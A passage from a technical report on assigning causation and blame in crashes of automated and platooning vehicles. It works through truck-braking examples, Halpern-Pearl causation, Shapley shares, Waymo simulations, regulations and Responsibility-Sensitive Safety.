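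A status message would have identified Skynet as a car and given its speed, so Talos would not have needed to infer these from noisy laser readings. But the message might have come too late, because Skynet was standing still when Talos began to pass. The position it reported might also have been too imprecise. In the Volkswagen tests, even stationary cars typically reported their position about a metre off to one side, which is a large error when two cars are squeezing past each other.

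Skynet could not have announced that it was going to move forward until Talos pulled out, because only then did Skynet's planner find a clear path. Talos could have announced its plan earlier, since it had already chosen a path around Skynet. That would have helped only if Cornell's software had applied the message to a car outside its lane polygon.

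## Testing which failures caused the crash

Once the two vehicles' records are on one timeline, the investigator can test each failure by asking whether the vehicles would still have crashed without it. This test works well when the crash needed every failure, but it wrongly rules out every failure when any one of them would have been enough. Computer scientists and philosophers have found ways to handle this case and to quantify responsibility. The results still depend on which failures the investigator lists and on what each vehicle should have done instead.

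### Two trucks and two failures

Suppose two trucks are travelling at 22 metres a second, 12 metres apart, when the leader brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The follower should receive a message, react in 0.2 seconds and brake just as hard. But the message is lost, so the follower relies on radar and reacts in 0.5 seconds. Its brakes are also worn, so it slows at only 6 metres per second squared.

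Two formulas give the outcome:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

gap left = starting gap + leader's braking distance − speed × reaction time − follower's braking distance

The leader stops in 22² ÷ 14 = 34.57 metres. If nothing fails, the follower needs the same distance plus 4.4 metres for its reaction, which leaves 7.6 metres between the trucks. Worn brakes increase the follower's braking distance to 22² ÷ 12 = 40.33 metres.

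| Case | Reaction | Follower's braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.2 s | 7 m/s² | 7.6 m left |
| Lost message only | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 1.0 m left |
| Weak brakes only | 0.2 s | 6 m/s² | 1.8 m left |
| Both | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | Crash |

With both failures the formula gives minus 4.8 metres, so the trucks collide. They touch while both are still moving, and the gap at a time t after the leader starts to brake is:

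gap = 12 − ½ × 7 × t² + ½ × 6 × (t − 0.5)²

The gap between the vehicles reaches zero after 2.87 seconds. By then the leader has slowed to 1.9 metres a second and the follower to 7.8, so they collide at a closing speed of about 5.9 metres a second, or 21 km/h.

### The but-for test

Under the usual legal test of causation, the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The follower would have stopped 1.8 metres short if the message had arrived, even with worn brakes, and 1 metre short if its brakes had been sound, even with the message lost. The lost message and the worn brakes are therefore both causes of the crash.

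The leader's braking passes too, though, like braking for a deer, it can be a cause without being a fault.

The result for the brakes depends on a margin of 1 metre, which a truck at this speed covers in 0.045 seconds. If the follower actually took 0.55 seconds to react, the lost message would have caused a crash by itself, and the weak brakes would no longer pass the test. A clock error of a tenth of a second is quite possible when two recorders disagree, and it would be more than enough to change the result. An investigator should repeat the calculation across the range of plausible values and report where the answer changes.

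### When either failure is enough

Now make both failures worse. The follower takes 0.6 seconds to react, and its brakes manage only 5 metres per second squared:

| Case | Reaction | Follower's braking | Closing speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reaction only | 0.6 s | 7 m/s² | 4.1 m/s |
| Weak brakes only | 0.2 s | 5 m/s² | 7.0 m/s |
| Both | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 7.8 m/s |

The late reaction alone uses up 13.2 metres, more than the gap. The weak brakes alone leave the follower 6.2 metres short of the room it needs. If the investigator removes either failure, the other still causes a crash, so neither passes the but-for test. The company responsible for the message and the company responsible for the brakes could each truthfully say that the trucks would have collided anyway.

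Asking how hard the trucks collided, instead of whether they did, removes part of the problem. Sound brakes would have cut the closing speed from 7.8 to 4.1 metres a second, and a prompt reaction would have cut it to 7.0. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the closing speed, so sound brakes would have removed about 72 per cent of it and a prompt reaction about 18 per cent. Both failures therefore made the collision more severe, the brakes much more so. But this doesn't help where the harm is the same at all these speeds, for instance if the slightest contact would have set off a chemical leak.

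### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines "actual causation" for cases like this. It describes a situation as a set of variables, with equations that set each variable's value from the others. For the trucks, the variables could be whether the reaction was late, whether the brakes were weak and whether there was a crash. The equation for the crash is "late and weak" in the first version of the example and "late or weak" in the second.

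The main idea is to apply the but-for test under altered circumstances. If the brakes in the second version had been sound, the late reaction would have determined whether the trucks crashed, so it counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, the weak brakes are also a cause, because they would have made the difference had the reaction been prompt. Further conditions limit which circumstances an investigator may alter, because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause.

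Those limits proved hard to get right, and there are now three versions of the definition. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed the newest and simplest, which lets the investigator hold other factors fixed only at the values they actually had. Halpern's example is a forest that burns after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. If the fire needed both, each is a cause under all three versions. If either was enough, each is still a cause under the two older versions, but under the newest only the match and the lightning together are a cause, and each alone is "part" of one.

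For the trucks, the newest version gives the most useful answer. It distinguishes a crash that needed both failures from one that needed only one, while including both failures in the explanation. An investigator can report that neither failure made the difference alone but the two together did.

The definition can also handle a failure that would have caused the crash if another had not caused it first. In a well-known example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had not. The but-for test therefore gives the absurd result that Suzy's throw was not a cause. Halpern adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle and holds fixed the fact that Billy's did not. The bottle then breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause and Billy's does not.

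Suppose the software in a following truck never orders the brakes to act, and an inspection finds that the brakes would have failed anyway. If the investigator's model includes a variable for whether the brakes failed when ordered to act, the software error is the cause and the broken brakes are not, because they never received an order. Without that variable, the model gives no way to tell the two failures apart.

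Halpern and Pearl accept that every causal claim is relative to a model. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) goes further and concludes that judgements of actual causation are subjective. This is uncomfortable for a court, but a written choice of variables is better than one hidden in an expert's intuition, because the other side's expert can challenge it. Halpern claims only that a definition can be useful, not that he can prove it is the right one.

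### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the same idea into a number. They count how many other facts would have to change before the factor became decisive, and call the smallest such number k:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Elections illustrate the degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other votes that would have to change before one voter could change the result alone. In a 6–5 vote, each winning voter could already do so, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch first, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

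In the first version of the truck crash, removing either failure prevents the crash, so each has a degree of 1. In the second, each failure becomes decisive only after the other is removed, so each has a degree of 1/2.

These numbers are useful to engineers. A degree of 1 means that repairing that failure alone would have prevented the crash, and a lower degree means that it would not have. The numbers are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 2 in the first version and 1 in the second. It would be strange to use them to divide damages, because each company would pay for all of one crash but only half of a worse one.

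Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what a party knew, or should have known, before it acted. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the party had reason to consider, weighted by their probability. Suppose a haulier knows its brakes are worn and believes that one braking message in a hundred is lost. With brakes that manage 6 metres per second squared, an emergency stop like this one ends in a crash only if the message is lost, so the degree of blame is 0.01. With brakes that manage 5, the truck crashes either way:

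degree of blame = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × ½ = 0.995

This fits common sense better than the degree of responsibility, which is lower for the worse brakes. The first haulier relied on a backup that nearly always works, while the second sent out a truck that could not stop.

### Shapley shares

The shares assigned to the failures have to add up to the total. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, meets this requirement. To calculate it, the investigator adds the failures one at a time, in every possible order, records how much each one changes the outcome when added, and averages those changes for each failure.

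In the first version of the crash, the second failure turns a safe stop into a collision. Each failure comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half of the fault. In the second version, the first failure causes the collision and the other adds nothing, so each again gets half.

| | Both failures needed | Either failure enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Each passes | Neither passes |
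| Halpern's newest definition | Each is a cause | Only the pair is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, such as that all the blame is assigned and that members' names don't affect their shares. But as the table shows, it cannot distinguish two crashes with very different causes.

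It can distinguish the failures if the outcome is the closing speed instead of a yes or no. In the second version, the late reaction adds 4.1 metres a second if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes after the weak brakes, an average of 2.4. The weak brakes add 7.0 if they come first and 3.7 if they come second, an average of 5.4. The late reaction therefore gets about 31 per cent of the closing speed and the brakes 69 per cent, whereas the same crash split fifty-fifty when the outcome was a yes or no.

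### Adding the gap to the list

The 12-metre gap could also count as a failure. Suppose the safe gap was 17 metres. In the first version, a follower with a late reaction and weak brakes would have stopped with 24 centimetres to spare if it had kept that gap, so the crash required all three failures. Whichever failure comes last in the order causes the collision, so each gets a third of the fault instead of a half.

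The second version changes more. With a 17-metre gap, the weak brakes still cause a crash without help, but the late reaction causes one only if the gap is short as well. Across the six possible orders, the weak brakes tip the balance four times and each of the others once:

| | Late reaction | Weak brakes | Short gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weak brakes enough alone | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

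Listing a third factor cuts the late reaction's share from a half to a sixth. A company that wants to pay less therefore has a reason to add other people's mistakes to the list. Adding the leader's braking to the first version would reduce each share from a third to a quarter, although the leader did nothing wrong.

The shares also depend on how the investigator groups the factors. Suppose the follower's haulier both neglected the brakes and chose the gap. In the first version, its two shares of 1/3 add up to 2/3. If the investigator instead treats the haulier as one contributor and the company behind the lost message as the other, each gets a half. Both calculations are correct. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that such a value measures each player only against the others in the same model, whereas Chockler and Halpern designed their degree of responsibility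 for comparison between models. In the first version, that degree stays at 1 however many necessary factors the investigator adds.

The parties should therefore agree on the list, and on whether to count failures or companies, before anyone calculates shares. Even then, it is safer to use the shares to rank the failures or companies than to set how much each company pays. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that a share's exact value may mean little even when the order is informative. Courts have their own ways of dividing a loss and do not have to follow any of these formulas.

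### When stopping is a matter of chance

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends Shapley shares to cases where the outcome of an action, such as braking, is uncertain. In its example, two automated vehicles approach a junction in snow. The first has a 0.2 chance of sliding on if it brakes, and the second has a 0.6 chance if it brakes. Neither brakes, and they collide.

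Mu and Najib start from a test known as NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A vehicle's choice counts if it belongs to a set of choices that guarantees the crash, and the rest of the set would not guarantee it. To get shares, they work out the chance of a crash if only some of the vehicles keep to their actual choice while the others do their best to avoid it:

| Vehicles that do not brake | Chance of a crash |
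|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

first vehicle's share = ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second vehicle's share = ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88 because there was a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both vehicles had braked. Leaving the remaining 0.12 unassigned is sensible, since neither vehicle could have prevented it.

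The first vehicle gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. That seems fair if the difference comes from the slope of the road. But suppose the second vehicle slides more because its owner never replaced the tyres. With good tyres, it would have had a 0.2 chance of sliding, and each vehicle's share would have been 0.48. The owner's neglect halves the second vehicle's share and raises the first's. An investigator can avoid this by listing the tyres as a separate failure.

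*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that Shapley shares may put more blame on whoever contributes more to the shared task. A platoon leader whose software does most of the coordinating might be blamed simply because it is involved in everything the platoon does.

### Rerunning a crash in simulation

The truck example assumes steady braking and one reaction time. In a real crash, the software may brake gently, recalculate and brake harder. Counterfactual simulation applies the but-for test to such behaviour by reconstructing the crash on a computer, changing one factor and running the simulation again.

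The driverless-car company Waymo used the method on a large scale. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix with a trained operator behind the wheel and 65,000 miles without one. An operator who takes over may prevent a collision, so Waymo simulated what the car would have done in the next few seconds if left alone. It gave the car's software the position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover. It used the software version that the car had been running, because it had already used the same incidents to improve later versions.

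The study counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. In 14 of the real contacts, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car, which an operator can do little about. The simulated contacts included 14 angled collisions and nine sideswipes, where an operator can often step in. Counting only real crashes would have left out most of the angled collisions and sideswipes.

Schwall and colleagues call such results "informative, but not definitive". They were measuring the safety of a fleet, where errors in individual simulations may partly cancel out, but an investigator of one crash can't rely on that.

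In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated real fatal crashes of human-driven vehicles from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with Waymo's software. The software prevented collisions in 12 of 16 simulated conflicts. A model of a sober human driver who always watches the danger prevented ten, made five less severe and did not help in one. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, and the model driver reduced it by 84 per cent. All the researchers named on the 2020 study worked for Waymo, and the 2026 study also tests Waymo's product, so outsiders have good reason to repeat it.

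*CrashAgent* (2025) uses software to rebuild crashes from US government reports, identify who was responsible and generate a version in which one vehicle behaves differently and avoids the collision. This could save an investigator time, but a vehicle that could have avoided a crash is not necessarily at fault, because in most two-vehicle crashes either vehicle could have avoided the collision. *XMind* (2026), a paper on automated driving with language models, describes a more useful application, in which researchers use simulation to separate failures that a car's planning software could have avoided from those it could not.

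The most valuable simulation for cooperating trucks would go further than the MIT and Cornell engineers did by reasoning from their logs. It would run both trucks' software together with the recorded messages, then repeat the run with the lost message delivered or the worn brakes restored.

### Testing a sensor supplier

A simulation can show that a faulty sensor would have caused the crash, but someone still has to establish whether the sensor was faulty. *Accountability and Insurance in IoT Supply Chain* (Ge and Zhu, 2022) proposes a statistical test for this and applies it to truck platooning. The following truck in its example uses ordinary adaptive cruise control, which relies on radar or a laser sensor and uses no messages from other trucks.

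The analysis compares a working sensor, which reports the true distance to the leader, with a faulty one, which overstates that distance and so makes the truck follow too closely. In the two-truck example, a sensor that read 2 metres too far would reduce the real gap from 12 metres to 10, and the 0.5-second reaction time alone would then cause a crash.

The investigator puts the truck through the same test several times and measures how far its gap is from the intended one. Single measurements are noisy, so the investigator averages them. If neither possibility is more likely at the start, the rule is to blame the supplier when the average gap is too short by more than half the suspected sensor error. (The threshold that Ge and Zhu print lacks a minus sign, but their error rates are right.) The reliability depends on one number:

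d = √(number of tests) × sensor error ÷ noise

With a sensor error of 2 metres and noise of 2 metres, two of the values that Ge and Zhu use, their formulas give:

| Tests | Chance of catching a faulty sensor | Chance of blaming a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 9 | 93% | 7% |
| 16 | 98% | 2% |

A single crash provides only one measurement, which is weak evidence. To repeat the measurement, the investigator needs a sensor that survived the crash and a fault that is still present.

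The test can also account for the supplier's reputation. If the investigator initially believes that the sensor is three times as likely to be faulty as sound, the chance of catching a faulty sensor with four tests rises from 84 to 94 per cent, but the chance of blaming a sound one doubles to 33 per cent, which is unfair to the supplier in a dispute about money. In another case study, Ge and Zhu describe an alternative that doesn't depend on the supplier's reputation. The investigator decides in advance what chance of wrongly blaming a sound sensor is acceptable. With a limit of 5 per cent, four tests would catch a faulty sensor 64 per cent of the time, and nine tests would catch it 91 per cent of the time.

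Ge and Zhu assume that the design of the cruise control is not to blame. For products with several suppliers, they suggest testing each part separately, with known parts in place of the others. This would find a bad sensor but could miss a conflict between two parts that each work properly, like the one between the brake unit and cruise control that stopped the US government's platooning trial. A faulty sensor may also have made no difference to the crash, like the broken brake light in the deer example.

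### The choice of baseline

Every what-if test compares the crash with an alternative, and the choice of alternative can decide the result. In the first version of the truck example, the lost message passes the but-for test because the follower should have reacted in 0.2 seconds. If the proper standard were 0.4 seconds, the lost message would fail the test, because the follower with weak brakes would have crashed even if it had reacted in that time. It would still have needed 2.6 metres more than it had. The result changes when the standard is about 0.28 seconds.

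A human baseline would be worse still for platoons. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver whose leader suddenly brakes. At gaps of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, the simulated driver took about a second to respond. A 12-metre gap at 22 metres a second is 0.55 seconds, within that range. A driver who took a full second to respond and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would hit the leader at 7 metres a second, harder than the truck with a lost message and worn brakes. Compared with that driver, the truck's two failures would appear to have made the crash less severe. The sensible baseline for a platoon is the same truck working as its makers promised.

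The argument over baselines became public in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, replied that a careful driver would already have adjusted to the chaos of the school run or taken another route.

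A rough calculation supports Koopman's point. Over a given distance, equally hard braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. Braking from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 289 − 36 = 253, the square of 15.9, so a car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her. The limit where she was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US safety board. Waymo's comparison may be accurate about reactions, but it doesn't account for the choice of speed because it starts both drivers at 17 mph.

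In June 2026, Waymo answered part of this objection by introducing a new reference driver, built with TU Delft on the work of Schumann and colleagues, that can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids entering a conflict (Waymo, 2026). But the choice of settings still influences which crashes count as avoidable. The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested it on a third. In one test with an oncoming car, letting the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans reduced its collision rate from 82 to 52 per cent.

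No baseline is neutral, but an investigator can try several and report which conclusions hold under all of them. For the two trucks, that means reporting the 0.28-second threshold along with the verdict.

### How the others would have reacted

If one vehicle had behaved differently, the others might have too. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) makes the other vehicle follow a fixed path whatever the automated vehicle does. Schumann and colleagues also assume the other vehicle does not react. This assumption makes a simulation easier to run and check, but it can produce crashes that would never have happened.

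Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that starts to slow for a pedestrian. Its operator sees that the pedestrian will not cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation without the operator, the car keeps slowing. The recorded car behind never slowed, because it had no need to, so it drives through the Waymo car in the simulation, although a real driver would probably have braked.

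The method has two stages. The first replays everyone else's recorded movements. If two vehicles overlap, the second replaces the other driver's recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve. Only the next few seconds matter, which limits what a driver could plausibly do. More than 99.9 per cent of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. However, the model gives only one response to each situation, but real drivers react at different speeds, and a slightly slower driver could turn a near miss into a crash.

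This hardly matters in the two-truck example, because the leader brakes for something ahead and does not respond to the follower. It matters far more in a negotiated merge, where each vehicle's plan depends on the other's replies. If the manufacturer cooperates, an investigator can rerun an automated vehicle's software with the same inputs, which is impossible with a human driver.

### Access to the software

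The main obstacle to these tests is often getting the developer's cooperation. Waymo owns both the driving software and the models of human behavior that Schwall and colleagues used, so an outsider could read how the simulation worked but not repeat it. After the Santa Monica crash, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said that Waymo should release its video, including what the girl was doing before she came into view.

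Official investigators can learn more about what caused a crash than the public can. The NTSB used video from the car and from a school camera, and Waymo is a formal party to its investigation. The board had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March.

Waymo has also released research code for its new reference driver. The licence covers research, teaching and scientific publication but not commercial use, so a paid expert in a lawsuit may not be able to rely on the code. In any case, the code models the human driver used for comparison, not the software that was driving.

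If the manufacturer will not hand over its software, it could run the simulation itself on inputs the investigator chooses, with experts from both sides watching. Some questions can be answered without the software. The calculations for the two trucks use only speeds, distances, reaction times and braking rates, and Ge and Zhu's test uses only measurements of the gap. An investigator can use both to check whether a manufacturer's simulation is plausible before relying on it.

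## Judging each vehicle's conduct against a standard

In the two-truck example, the lost message and the worn brakes both contributed to the crash, but the companies behind them are at fault only if they failed to meet a standard that applied to them. That standard may come from traffic law, vehicle regulations, an industry specification or the manufacturer's own safety claims. Nearly all of these deal with one vehicle and its surroundings and offer little guidance on how far a vehicle may rely on another's messages.

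### The careful and competent driver

In Britain, a human driver commits an offence by driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same comparison for software, requiring the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

UN negotiators chose a similar test. Their draft rules required an ADS to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). UN News (2026) describes the version adopted in June in much the same terms.

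The test suits situations that people also face, such as slowing down near a school, but it suits a platoon badly. No careful person would follow a truck at 22 metres a second with a gap of 12 metres, so on a strict reading every such platoon is at fault before anything goes wrong. A more generous reading compares overall safety and allows the short gap if the technology makes up for it. The legislators probably intended this second reading, but an investigator can't use it to decide what the following truck should have done in the half-second before a particular crash.

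### What the UN and EU rules require

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the main conduct rules from the UN draft. The ADS "shall not cause a collision", must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The draft sets no numerical limits.

Read literally, a ban on causing a collision would be violated by a truck that brakes for a deer, since its braking passes the but-for test. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed guidance that would narrow the rule's role. If the ADS helped to cause a collision during approval testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and show that it had dealt with it. After approval, collisions would fall under the monitoring rules and the law of the country where they happen, and that law would determine fault.

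The UN rules rely instead on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The negotiators' Japanese co-chair said that the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and later monitoring matter more than pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

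A safety case is valuable to an investigator because the manufacturer wrote it before the crash. Suppose it claims that a 12-metre gap is safe because the follower always starts braking within 0.2 seconds of the leader. The investigator can compare that claim with the crash records and with the manufacturer's earlier data. If the earlier data showed frequent delays of half a second, the manufacturer had reason to know that the claim was false. But the manufacturer sets its own standard, so the investigator must also ask whether the claim was reasonable.

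The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles are more specific. The 2022 text on EUR-Lex requires an ADS to follow local traffic rules and keep appropriate distances. It must also avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has cut in. If one has, the ADS must avoid a collision only when it has enough time, and the figures in the text amount to this:

minimum time to collision = closing speed ÷ 12 + 0.25

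Suppose a car 4.5 metres long moves into the middle of a 12-metre gap, travelling 20 km/h (5.6 metres a second) slower than the truck behind. The truck is then 3.75 metres from the car and would close that distance in 0.67 seconds. This is below the threshold of 0.71 seconds, so the rule does not require the truck to avoid the car. If the car were only 15 km/h slower, the truck would have 0.9 seconds and would have to avoid it.

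Manufacturers must also consider "miscommunication" when they choose test scenarios, so a company that never tested a lost or false message would have trouble defending its design. These rules do not cover platoons whose following drivers must stay attentive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, so an investigator needs the version that applied when the vehicle gained approval.

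### Following-distance laws and platoon exemptions

Every US state has a rule against following too closely, according to the insurance-data company Verisk. Some states set a minimum gap in feet or seconds, and others leave the distance to judgement. At 22 metres a second, a two-second rule would require a gap of 44 metres, so a platoon travelling with 12-metre gaps would break it continuously.

At least 19 states have therefore made exceptions for platoons, according to an undated count by Verisk that may be out of date. Some permit platooning generally, while others allow only testing or limited commercial use.

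If a platoon is exempt from following-distance rules, driving with a short gap is not a traffic offence. The exemption also makes a civil claim harder to prove. In many states, an injured person can use the breach of a safety law to help prove negligence, but a motorist hurt in a crash with an exempt platoon cannot rely on the short gap alone and has to show that someone was careless in another way.

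The ordinary duty to take reasonable care still applies. A haulier could still be at fault for platooning in heavy rain, for sending out a truck with worn brakes or for ignoring a radio link that had dropped six times that week. The exemption may also end during a trip. If the law defines a platoon by its electronic link and the link fails, a truck that stays 12 metres behind the leader is arguably following too closely.

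The trucks that ran between Columbus and Indianapolis crossed from Ohio into Indiana, and a haulier on such a route needs permission in both states. Verisk points out that an insurer may cover a truck in a state that allows platooning, but the truck may then platoon in a state that doesn't.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Exemptions leave open how short a gap can reasonably be. The best-known mathematical attempt to answer this is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) at the driving-technology company Mobileye. RSS turns the legal duty of care into rules that software can check. It is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The car could still be in a crash, since a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one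 of them swerves into it. If every vehicle obeyed the rules, there would be no crashes.

For two vehicles in the same lane, RSS makes the follower responsible for the gap. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, set out the formula:

minimum gap = v × r + ½ × a × r² + (v + a × r)² ÷ (2 × b) − u² ÷ (2 × B)

- v is the follower's speed and u is the leader's.
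- r is the follower's response time.
- a is the follower's strongest acceleration during that time.
- b is the weakest braking the follower can count on.
- B is the strongest braking the leader is capable of.

The formula covers the worst case, in which the leader brakes as hard as it can while the follower is still accelerating, and the follower then brakes no harder than its guaranteed minimum. The gap can fall below the formula's minimum distance without a crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes each rule as a condition paired with a "proper response", which here means braking within the response time.

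Take two trucks at 22 metres a second. The follower can count on braking at 6 metres per second squared and might be accelerating at 0.5. With radar alone it responds in 0.5 seconds, and with braking messages in 0.2. The leader has declared that it can brake at no more than 7, but a follower that does not believe this has to allow for 8. With radar and the declared figure, the calculation is:

11 + 0.06 + 41.26 − 34.57 = 17.7 metres

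The other combinations give:

| What the follower trusts | Response time | Leader's strongest braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 22.1 m |
| Declared braking ability only | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 17.7 m |
| Braking messages only | 0.2 s | 8 m/s² | 14.9 m |
| Both | 0.2 s | 7 m/s² | 10.5 m |

A platoon with 12-metre gaps meets the RSS standard only if the follower relies on both the leader's warnings and the leader's reported braking data. If either is wrong, the gap was too short under RSS from the start.

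### Objections to the formula

Koopman and colleagues examined RSS in a joint project with Intel, which owned Mobileye and employed Weast, so their critique is sympathetic. They object that nobody knows the braking figures exactly. A leader may stop faster than expected because its owner fitted better tyres, and a follower may stop more slowly because its brakes are hot or wet. If a wet lane reduced the follower's guaranteed braking in the example to 4 metres per second squared, the minimum gap with radar would rise from 17.7 to 38.4 metres. A vehicle that always allowed for the worst conditions would leave gaps too long for most people to accept.

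They also found a logical error in the formula, which compares where the two vehicles stop but ignores what happens on the way. Suppose the following truck can brake at 7 metres per second squared and the lead truck at only 5. With radar, the follower would stop in a shorter distance than the leader, so the formula allows a gap of zero. But the leader is already slowing during the half-second the follower takes to respond, so the trucks would collide while both were still moving. The corrected formula requires a gap of 2.6 metres. A platoon with 12-metre gaps easily meets that requirement, but the example shows that a gap can pass the original formula and still be unsafe.

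Message delays also make it harder to assign blame under RSS, where blame falls on a vehicle that broke the rules after the "blame time", roughly the moment when the situation became dangerous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that when information takes time to arrive, two cars may calculate different blame times, and it is not obvious that a blame time always exists. Two cooperating trucks with delayed messages could each calculate that the other broke the rules first.

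Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who created RSS, anticipated part of the criticism in 2017, when they wrote that regulators would need to help choose the model's values. That is a fair answer to the uncertainty about brakes, though it leaves the hardest decision to someone else. Their follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), extends the guarantees to any pattern of braking, including a smoother one, but they still hold only if everyone complies. It also argues that vehicles can keep safe distances without reducing the flow of traffic. It predates Koopman and colleagues' paper, so it does not respond to their correction.

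Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into small sets, such as a dry, flat road, and proving a safe gap for each. The software may still pick the wrong set, but the proof holds within each one. They would let a vehicle take account of V2V information in the same way. A platoon could use 12 metres on a dry road with a working link and a longer gap in all other conditions. This is the most useful form of RSS for an investigator, who can ask whether the truck was using the right gap for the conditions instead of the vaguer question of whether it took enough care.

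Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has no legal force of its own. An expert can use it to argue that the gap between two vehicles was unreasonable, and the other side can challenge the parameter values the expert used.

### How far to trust a message

A follower can act on a braking message at once, wait for its own sensors to confirm the message, or keep a gap long enough that it doesn't need the message. *PoF* (2021) reports research in which V2V messages cut the safe following distance from 2 seconds to as little as 0.5, or from 44 metres to 11 at 22 metres per second, a reduction that depends on the messages being true.

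The cost of checking is easy to calculate for the two trucks. Suppose a cautious follower brakes at 3 metres per second squared when the message arrives, then at its full 6 once radar confirms that the leader is slowing. With the leader's braking ability known, the minimum gaps are:

| Policy | Follower's response | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | Full braking after 0.2 s | 10.5 m |
| Checking | Gentle braking after 0.2 s, full braking after 0.5 s | 13.8 m |
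| No reliance | Full braking after 0.5 s | 17.7 m |

A vehicle following at 12 metres has to act on a message before radar can confirm it. Requiring every vehicle to verify every message would therefore ban the closest platoons. *Balancing Safety and Traffic Throughput in Cooperative Vehicle Platooning* (2019) found the same conflict in a simulation that varied how much of one another's planned movements the vehicles trusted. With no trust, the gaps grew a great deal whenever the platoon accelerated. Full trust improved traffic flow, but a vehicle that braked suddenly could slightly breach the safety limit.

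The follower can do much of its checking before an emergency, though. It can compare messages with radar readings of the truck ahead for minutes beforehand, and its software can stop relying on a leader whose reports do not match. *PoF* proposes a further test, which checks that the vehicle with a given digital identity is physically following in the platoon, so that an attacker elsewhere cannot join by radio.

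How much the follower should trust a message also depends on what action the message would trigger. A false message that makes it brake is usually just a nuisance, though hard braking could endanger whoever is behind, while one that makes it speed up or close the gap leaves it unprotected. A reasonable designer would have the truck act quickly on warnings but wait for confirmation before reducing its safety margin. No regulation yet requires this, but an investigator could reasonably fault software that did the opposite.

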